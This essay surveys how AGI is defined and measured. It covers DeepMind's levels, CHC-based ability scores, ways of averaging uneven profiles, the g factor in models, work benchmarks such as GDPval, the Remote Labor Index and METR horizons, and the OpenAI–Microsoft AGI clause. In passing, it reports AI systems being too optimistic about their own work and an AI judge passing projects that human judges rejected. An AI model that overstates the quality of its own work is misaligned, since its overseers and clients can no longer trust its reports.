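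The levels help explain why people who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI, since each may be right by a definition set at a different level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that the leading language models already were AGI because they could do so many different things. According to Morris and colleagues, their definition corresponds to Emerging AGI, Legg's earlier definition to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's, which is about outperforming people at paid work, to Virtuoso AGI, three levels above Emerging.

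The scheme is vaguer about generality than about performance. To reach a given level, a system must meet that level's standard on "most" cognitive tasks. According to a footnote, the proportion will probably be very high but less than 100 percent. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on 60 percent of tasks and no better than an unskilled person on the rest. It is a Virtuoso AGI if "most" means more than half, but an Emerging AGI, three levels lower, if "most" means 90 percent.

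Generality also has only two values, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five levels of generality, based on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters. That seems an improvement, because a system that could do all of a hospital's paperwork but couldn't hold a conversation would be neither narrow nor general in the ordinary sense.

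Morris and colleagues chose not to propose a set of tasks. They thought people from many organisations and disciplines should help choose them, and that testers should keep adding new ones. Morris told Scientific American that finding the right tasks was "an active area of research". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of systems and any revision of the levels remain tied to Google DeepMind, which wrote the scheme. The company would then be grading its own products and its competitors'.

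A system's level can also depend on who is using it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, since many users didn't know how to prompt it well. They still hold that a system needs only to demonstrate its abilities to count as AGI, even if no company has put it to use. They measure how much a system does without supervision on a separate scale, so somebody could use a Virtuoso AGI merely as a tool.

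### The abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It is the most detailed attempt to turn a human standard into a score, and it uses a psychological theory of what human intelligence consists of. Its 33 signatories include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the theory.

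Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges mental abilities in three layers. It draws on over a century of research in which people took many different mental tests and researchers looked at which scores rise and fall together. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which word went with which picture. The middle layer groups narrow abilities that go together into broad ones, such as memory, and the top layer is general intelligence. Most major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

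Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten broad abilities and give each a tenth of the total score. They say other weights would also be reasonable, but equal ones emphasize breadth. The table gives an example of what each ability involves and the scores out of ten for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
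| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip to fit the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
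| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Telling whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying out a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's ten marks are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has two marks for deduction, four for working out general rules from examples, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. In the adaptation task, the system has to discover an unstated rule for sorting cards when the only feedback is whether each choice was right. GPT-5 lost two marks on working out general rules and one on adaptation, so it scored seven.

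Retrieval includes not making things up. One question asks for the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign, and a good answer points out that there was no such campaign. Both models got no marks for this part because they invented facts so often.

The paper specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and a person judges whether the system can do each task, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a high score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They recommend rephrasing questions or using similar ones to guard against contamination. Specifying tasks makes the test harder to game than a published list of questions, but also harder to reproduce. They accept that different graders could give the same model different scores.

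The well-educated adult in the definition is more accomplished than the phrase suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the test, not just someone with a college degree. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus or can't keep a beat, so they would presumably score below 100. But the standard is one person's abilities, not the combined expertise of all educated people, so an AI could meet it without matching a specialist in every field.

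GPT-5's worst result was a score of zero in long-term memory storage. It could use anything it had read earlier in a conversation, but it could not store new experiences and recall them days later. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of amnesia. They argue that developers often use one ability to hide a weakness in another, which they call a "capability contortion". For example, a developer can feed a model a huge amount of text at the start of each conversation to make up for what it doesn't remember. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this expensive and expect it to fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated experience.

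Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. GPT-5's score of 57 is therefore a poor basis for judging whether GPT-6 Astra, a much later model, is AGI.

### How to average a jagged profile

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Researchers call such a pattern a jagged profile, and a single score for it depends heavily on the type of average. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth has a simple average of 90 percent, but its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero.

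The table compares this system with two others. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of 1/score across the ten abilities, and low scores reduce it even more than they reduce the geometric mean.

| Ten scores | Simple average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| All ten at 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

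By the simple average, the evenly competent system comes last. By the harmonic mean, it comes first.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the simple average but warn against relying on it. They give almost the same example, a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero for memory storage, and say that its amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

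Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the total itself should penalise gaps, since strength in one ability can't make up for a complete lack of another. Fourati uses a family of averages that includes all of those in the table:

M<sub>p</sub> = [ (s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n ]<sup>1/p</sup>

where:

- s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores for the n abilities.
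- p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. If p is 1, this is the simple average, and if p is −1, it is the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit, it becomes the lowest score.

Fourati's measure is the average of M<sub>p</sub> over every value of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24 on this measure, compared with a simple average of 58 (Fourati gives 58, not 57), and GPT-4 scores 7, compared with 27. Fourati also applied the measure to 17 benchmark scores for four models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and found that models with similar simple averages could differ a lot in how uneven their scores were.

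The penalty for a zero depends on an arbitrary choice. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Using a hundredth instead would give about 39. The measure is also very sensitive to improvement from zero. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30 percent for memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its simple average would be three points higher, while its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

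An average that heavily penalizes low scores also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. Fourati recalculates GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from its parts using a weighted geometric mean, and it falls from 70 percent to 19 percent because GPT-5 missed the single mark for adaptation. With enough subdivisions, everyone would have a zero somewhere. A deaf person might score zero for auditory processing, and therefore have a geometric mean of zero, despite being as intelligent as anyone else.

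Even a complete inability to form new long-term memories doesn't obviously rule out general intelligence. Henry Molaison, an American who could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on an IQ test, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Someone with his memory could reason about a problem for ten minutes but couldn't learn a new job, so the same impairment in a machine matters much more to some claims about its abilities than to others.

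*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, takes the worst result in each family, and requires every family to reach a threshold, so a strong result in one family can't make up for a weak one in another. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends heavily on where the thresholds are set. The proposal also reserves the level it calls AGI for systems that keep improving themselves without help, which most definitions based on human abilities don't require.

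All these methods give the same score to a system with full marks in everything. Hendrycks and colleagues count only such a system as AGI, so for them the choice of average affects how close a system seems to AGI, but not whether it qualifies. The choice matters more with a lower threshold, for example 90 percent, because the system with amnesia would then pass by the simple average.

### Comparing machines with a sample of people

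A claim that a machine matches an educated adult is more convincing if educated adults have taken the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, argues that existing tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. It sets out how to make such comparisons.

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list only partly overlaps with the ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, make speed a tenth of the score, but Burnell and colleagues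 would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Leaving speed out would raise GPT-5's simple average from 57 to 60.

The proposed procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, varied in format and difficulty, and checked by an independent party.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
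3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms, and publish the ten results with their margins of uncertainty.

"The 50th percentile" therefore means something different in the newer framework than in Google DeepMind's levels, although Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both papers. For reading X-rays, the levels would compare a system with people who know how to read them, while the newer framework would compare it with adults who finished secondary school, half of whom it might beat by lucky guessing.

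Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties matches at least 50 percent of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in every one. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, which is within the range psychologists usually find. Then only one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. Another one in eleven is below the median in all ten, and everyone else is above it in some and below it in others. A machine that reached the median in every faculty would therefore have more even abilities than most of the people it was compared with.

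The paper also describes a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty, which could match almost anyone in the sample at almost anything on the test. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

Burnell and colleagues differ from Hendrycks and colleagues over what counts as part of the system being tested. They would include its built-in tools, because people use the system with them and because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. A model that stores and retrieves notes well might then score highly on memory, where Hendrycks and colleagues would suspect a contortion. Burnell and colleagues accept that including tools can go too far. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result measures its ability to search. Giving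 people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure what the people or the system remember.

The framework is still a plan, and the three profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academic researchers to create such tests.

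### The g factor in people and in models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The g factor, which reflects this tendency, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores and helps predict how they will do at school and at work. If AI models' scores show a similar pattern, the models may seem to have general intelligence too.

The g factor, however, describes differences between people, not how much any one of them can do. If everyone in a country had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and therefore no g factor, but nobody would be any less intelligent. A single factor can also appear without broad ability. If 500 pocket calculators, some of them faulty, were tested on addition, division and square roots, the working ones would do well on everything and the faulty ones badly. A single factor would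 then account for most of the variation, even though none of the calculators could write a letter.

Several studies have found a strong general factor among language models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one that accounted for about 66 percent of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the factor was better evidence of achievement than of intelligence, because the results resembled accumulated knowledge in people more than the ability to solve new problems.

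Krakauer's own study collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, though only 42 percent of the possible scores were available. Nineteen models had results on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in these models' scores, far more than a single factor accounts for in people's.

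Krakauer gives good reasons for not treating models as a sample of people. Companies build each model to improve on the last, so newer models are better than old ones at everything. Different models also learn from much of the same text, and companies train them with the benchmarks in mind. To allow for improvement over time, Krakauer worked out how well each model did for its release date. The factor still accounted for 77 percent of the variation, so steady progress only partly explains it. Another likely explanation is the amount of computing used in training, which two studies cited by Hendrycks and colleagues found to be closely related to models' scores on many kinds of test.

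The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to signs that models have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that a second factor, related to long chains of reasoning, was emerging, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. The decline could also have occurred because the leading models all scored close to full marks, leaving only small and partly random differences between them, which weakens the correlations.

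Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. But subtracting the factor produces negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is high on one must be low on others. If these remaining scores vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25. The average is therefore not evidence of specialisation, although the pairs that stayed positive, such as competition mathematics and advanced science, may be.

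Psychologists also disagree about what causes the g factor in people. Some think it is a single underlying capacity, while others think different tests draw on overlapping skills, or skills help one another develop. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, told Scientific American that intelligence tests are snapshots of a culture's values and circumstances. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told the magazine that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", and that abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

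A test can be useful without agreement on what causes the g factor, as long as its scores predict other abilities, as they do in people. A student who passes a hard law exam can very probably also follow an argument in a meeting and notice when a client is upset, although the exam tests neither. But a machine with a given test score won't necessarily be able to do what a person with a similar score could, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. Testing ten abilities separately reduces this problem, because it relies less on one ability being a sign of another, but each score still comes from a small sample of tasks.

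Researchers can check whether the scores predict performance on tasks outside the test by comparing them with models' results on such tasks. Burnell and colleagues expect a connection because, in theory, a system that can't plan should struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding should struggle with complicated dealings between people. They acknowledge that researchers have yet to demonstrate these links, and that anyone who wants to use a system for a particular job should also test it on that job.

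## Paid work as the standard

Some definitions of AGI are based on whether machines can do the work that people do for pay, rather than on separate mental abilities. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, took this approach in a 2005 article. His central claim, quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011), is that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay.

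Nilsson also proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test. AI programs pass it if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. His lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), list 22 examples from a job bank with more than 1,500 entries. The examples include paralegal and computer programmer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor.

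*What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggests running the test with a list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial truck licence. MIRI admits this is a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass every exam, but an AGI could presumably train for each one much faster than a person.

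If human-level AI implies that machines can do most paid work, as Nilsson claimed, then machines that can't do that work aren't human-level. But his claim doesn't show that machines that pass his test are human-level, because a thousand separate programs, each built for one job, could do most paid work between them without any of them being general. Nilsson argued against reaching the goal that way. He wanted a single system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

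### The wording of OpenAI's charter

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, where the term means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans" at most work with economic value. The company didn't specify how to count "most", how much autonomy is enough, or what it means to outperform someone.

"Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages. A system that can do only 80 percent of the tasks in every job can do most tasks but no whole job. Counting jobs can also give a different result from counting wages. In a town with six carers who earn $30,000 each and three accountants who earn $100,000 each, a system that can only do accounting can do a third of the jobs, but those jobs earn 62.5 percent of the wages.

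The charter makes no exception for manual work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, and that the tasks robots can do take up 34 percent of working hours. If the three-quarters is also a share of hours, all physical tasks together take up about 45 percent of working time. A system without a body could then qualify only by outperforming people at roughly nine-tenths of all other work, including work that consists mainly of dealing with people face to face.

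"Highly autonomous" is equally open to interpretation. A program that drafts a contract in a minute may still need a lawyer to check every clause, and the charter sets no limit on how much help is allowed. *The OpenAI Mission*, written by Brockman and Sutskever when OpenAI announced a new legal structure to raise money, gives the same definition but with "automated systems" in place of "highly autonomous systems". Even a washing machine is automated, so this condition is much weaker.

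Definitions also differ on whether a machine has to outperform people or only match them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition close to OpenAI's but requires only performance "at or above human level". A machine that did every job exactly as well as people would be AGI by this definition but not by OpenAI's, unless being faster or cheaper counts as outperforming. The paper also emphasizes measurable performance rather than whether a system pursues goals by itself.

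OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives another definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. A system could meet that description and still be unable to do most jobs because it can't do physical work.

### Ability, price and permission

The blogger amistrongeryet, in *Beyond the Turing Test*, thinks the key question about AI is now whether it can hold down a job, rather than whether it can think. This standard is attractive partly because it is public. Employers and customers decide what counts as good work, and most of them don't care whether a machine is AGI. The standard is also hard to fake for long. Developers can prepare a model for a hundred exam questions, but a hotel receptionist meets new guests with new problems every day, and the hotel will replace a receptionist who drives guests away.

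Paid work is an imperfect standard for ability because cost, laws and preferences also affect whether machines do a job. According to Anthropic, robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks, though they can physically do far more. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. As an example of a legal limit, a court won't accept a machine as a juror, however well it weighs evidence.

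In its account of human-level AI, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tells readers to "Think feasibility, not adoption". It sets aside tasks like jury service, where being human is an advantage. It also distinguishes a machine that can replace a person at any cost from one that can do so at the same cost as the person. A robot that could do a nurse's job for $10 million a year would meet only the first standard, and no hospital would use it in place of its nurses.

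Nilsson came to a similar view and revised the employment test to measure whether people could automate a job, whether or not anyone has. The difference can be large. In a survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast for full automation of labor was 69 years later than the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task.

However, the revision makes the standard easier to fake, because it no longer requires paying customers and someone must again design a test. Anyone who uses paid work as a standard must therefore choose between market evidence, which also reflects prices and laws, and test results, which developers can prepare for.

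The jobs people are paid to do also change over time. Nilsson pointed out that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. The computer scientist Ernest Davis adds that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over the tasks people did in it. Suppose that, in the town with the carers and accountants, the accounting system puts all three accountants out of work. Only the carers still earn wages, so the system goes from covering 62.5 percent of the wages people earn to covering none, although it is as capable as before. Fixing the list of jobs at a date, such as 2018, would prevent this, but the list would match the economy less well over time.

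### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI introduced a test called GDPval in September 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the highest-scoring model at launch, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, which is now several generations old, won or tied in 70.9 percent.

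GDPval covers mostly work that people do at a computer. In its original form, the model gets complete instructions, all the files it needs and one attempt, so it doesn't have to find out what the client wants or respond to criticism of a first draft. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, describe the result as near parity with people on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search. They argue that the result shows how much models could help people, but doesn't measure whether models can complete a whole project.

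Their own test uses 240 freelance projects, most of them from workers on the website Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, and the professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200, though some projects took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000. One client wanted a 3D model of their engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

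Three human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's. The AI succeeds if a majority judge that its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects on which the AI succeeds.

In October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. The following summer, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 percent for the model of that name, released on November 9, 2026. The next best systems are Claude Opus 5.5, at 21.3 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, at 20.8 percent, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

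Part of the early rise came from better test conditions rather than better models. The first tests limited spending to $30 per project. By the summer, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the systems had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this useful because the systems tended to be too optimistic about their own work. These changes seem fair, since a freelancer would also have proper software and check the work before sending it.

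A score of 41.3 percent is also closer to human performance than it looks. If two equally good freelancers did the same projects and the judges never called a tie, each would win half the comparisons and score 50 percent. Ties count in favor of both, so a second professional would probably score between 50 and 100 percent. On GDPval, too, 50 percent is roughly parity if ties are rare.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaves out a lot of paid work, including physical labor, projects that require talking to clients (such as tutoring and customer service), and projects whose success takes a long time to judge. Its projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They are also freelance projects, which a client has already separated from the rest of a business and described in writing. Hinchcliffe points out that the 41.3 percent figure is not the share of the world's jobs that AI can take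 over.

Judging the work is expensive, and the Center for AI Safety tried having an AI do it. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, so paid work is hard to fake only if the customer checks it.

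### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the model. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a falling curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's 50 percent time horizon, is based on how long the tasks take people. The model itself may need only a few minutes.

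Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) gives figures of this kind for GPT-6. Its horizon is 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate but only 70 minutes at 80 percent. METR's type of curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>k</sup>)

where:

- p is the chance that the model completes a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the 50 percent horizon.
- k controls how steeply the curve falls.

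With h at 12 hours, an 80 percent horizon of 70 minutes requires k to be about 0.6, which is a gentle slope. If the curve keeps the same shape further out, the model would complete about a third of tasks that take people 40 hours, but its horizon at 90 percent success would be only about 18 minutes. The success rate a model needs depends on the job. A pharmacist can't use a model that fails half the time, but a programmer can if they can test whether the code works.

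The horizon is weak evidence about work outside software. METR's tasks also have clear goals, and a program can usually score the result. METR typically uses times from people who are new to the project, so an employee who has worked on it for years might need much less than 12 hours for the same task.

### Why the tests disagree

A system can score much higher when tested on separate tasks than on whole jobs, even when the work is the same. Consider a bookkeeper who closes a company's accounts each month in 20 linked steps, such as matching payments to invoices and calculating the tax due. Each step uses the results of the one before, and one uncorrected mistake makes the final accounts wrong. If a system does each step correctly 95 percent of the time, its chance of getting the whole job right is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 percent. The table gives the result for other success rates.

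| Success on each step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

The system would score 95 percent on a test that set each step separately and supplied the correct figures from the previous step. The company cares only about the finished accounts, which would be wrong in nearly two months out of three.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. A person who got one step in 20 wrong would do just as badly without checking, but people often notice that a total looks odd and go back over the work. If a checker catches four out of five mistakes, success on each step rises to 99 percent and success on the whole job to 82 percent. If the checker is a person, though, the system is less autonomous and may no longer meet the charter's definition.

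Mistakes may also cluster. If the system gets every step right in 19 months out of 20 and every step wrong in the other month, it scores 95 percent on both the steps and the whole job. If it does 19 of the 20 steps perfectly but can never calculate the tax, it still scores 95 percent on the steps but never finishes the job. An average task score of 95 percent is therefore compatible with any success rate on whole jobs from 0 to 95 percent.

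The results suggest that missing skills matter at least as much as accumulated mistakes. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index was flat or slightly higher for projects that took people longer. If accumulated mistakes were the main problem, longer projects would fail more often, because they have more steps. Models could do some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a video game by playing it, both of which a skilled person can do quickly.

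GPT-6's time horizons also fit this explanation. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in each hour of work, a system with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of nearly 4 hours. GPT-6's reported 80 percent horizon is 70 minutes, so the model must fail at many short tasks for reasons other than their length.

The three tests disagree partly because they include different work. GDPval is weighted towards documents, which models handle well. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in design, video and architecture, where a model has to operate unfamiliar software and judge how the result looks. When Scale Labs analyzed failures from early systems, the most common problems were poor quality, in 45.6 percent of cases, and incomplete work, in 35.7 percent.

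None of these tests comes close to covering "most economically valuable work". A system could get full marks on all three and still be unable to do the work of a dishwasher or a home health aide, two of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

### Results in real workplaces

Trials with an actual employer avoid some of these gaps. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch is a single employer with unusual work, but that work is research done at a computer, which should suit language models better than most jobs do. The result therefore counts against the claim that these models already outperform people at most paid work.

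Running a business is a harder test of autonomy. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI managed by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. The loss alone is weak evidence of bad management, since many shops with human managers also lose money at first, but few human managers would approve leave that way.

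Figures on hiring and adoption are much weaker evidence. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found less use of AI at work than the industry's claims suggest. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff. It also cites a finding that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among people aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent lower than expected. A company may hire more people because AI makes each of them more productive, or because it needs them to correct the AI's mistakes.

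## Definitions in contracts, laws and forecasts

A company that may stop paying its partner once AGI exists can't leave the definition of AGI open indefinitely, as philosophers can, because somebody has to decide which day the payments end. Regulators and forecasters also need a rule that they can apply by a certain date, and they have chosen very different ones.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

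When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the exclusion was meant to prevent a single profit-driven company from controlling a technology that might change the world.

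The contract became public years later, as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is almost the same as the one in OpenAI's charter but says "a highly autonomous system" instead of "systems". The contract therefore seems to require one system that does most of the work by itself, whereas a hundred specialised programs might together satisfy the charter.

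According to OpenAI's own description of its structure, "the board determines when we've attained AGI" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). This made it clear who would decide, and OpenAI and Microsoft never had to agree on how to count economically valuable work. But the board had no stated test to apply, so Microsoft would have struggled to prove a declaration wrong. OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI, because Microsoft's rights to the new technology would then lapse. Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025).

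In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the companies reportedly added a second trigger called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to, which was then $92 billion for Microsoft. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as a requirement that the systems generate about $100 billion, and many people concluded that the companies had defined AGI as $100 billion in profit. According to the later report in The Decoder, however, the AI only had to be capable of generating the profits, and Microsoft had to approve the method for determining this.

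Whether a company's technology could earn $92 billion is harder to check than whether the company has already earned it, because the answer depends on future prices, competitors and customers. OpenAI's accounts would have been little help, since it was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Microsoft's say over the method protected it against generous assumptions by the board, but also let Microsoft stall by objecting to every method OpenAI proposed.

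Profit is poor evidence of generality. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and a general system might earn little if several rivals sold equally good ones. The profit threshold makes more sense as a condition for ending a business deal. Once the investors could expect to receive everything they were owed, they would have no strong claim to the next invention, however intelligent.

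By 2025 Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called talk of AGI milestones a form of benchmark hacking and said that the real test would be the world economy growing by 10 percent a year. This test has the advantage that statisticians with no stake in either company publish the figure. But growth could reach 10 percent years after a machine could do most jobs, because laws or a shortage of computers might hold it down. The two sides discussed another compromise, replacing AGI with artificial superintelligence, which would have postponed the argument without making the threshold clearer.

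Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The companies also made fewer terms depend on that declaration. The table compares the October terms with the ones that replaced them six months later.

| What Microsoft had | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
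| Exclusivity | Until AGI | None |
| Rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The panel made a self-serving declaration of AGI much less likely to succeed, but nobody outside the companies knew how it would judge one. The Decoder complained that the companies had published no definition, criteria or list of members. The panel could also only verify a declaration that OpenAI made, so it could not have acted if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet about it. That risk was perhaps small, because a verified declaration would have freed OpenAI from paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, a share reported in Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

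The same agreement also contained a different kind of limit, one that an engineer could measure. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been achieved, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power.

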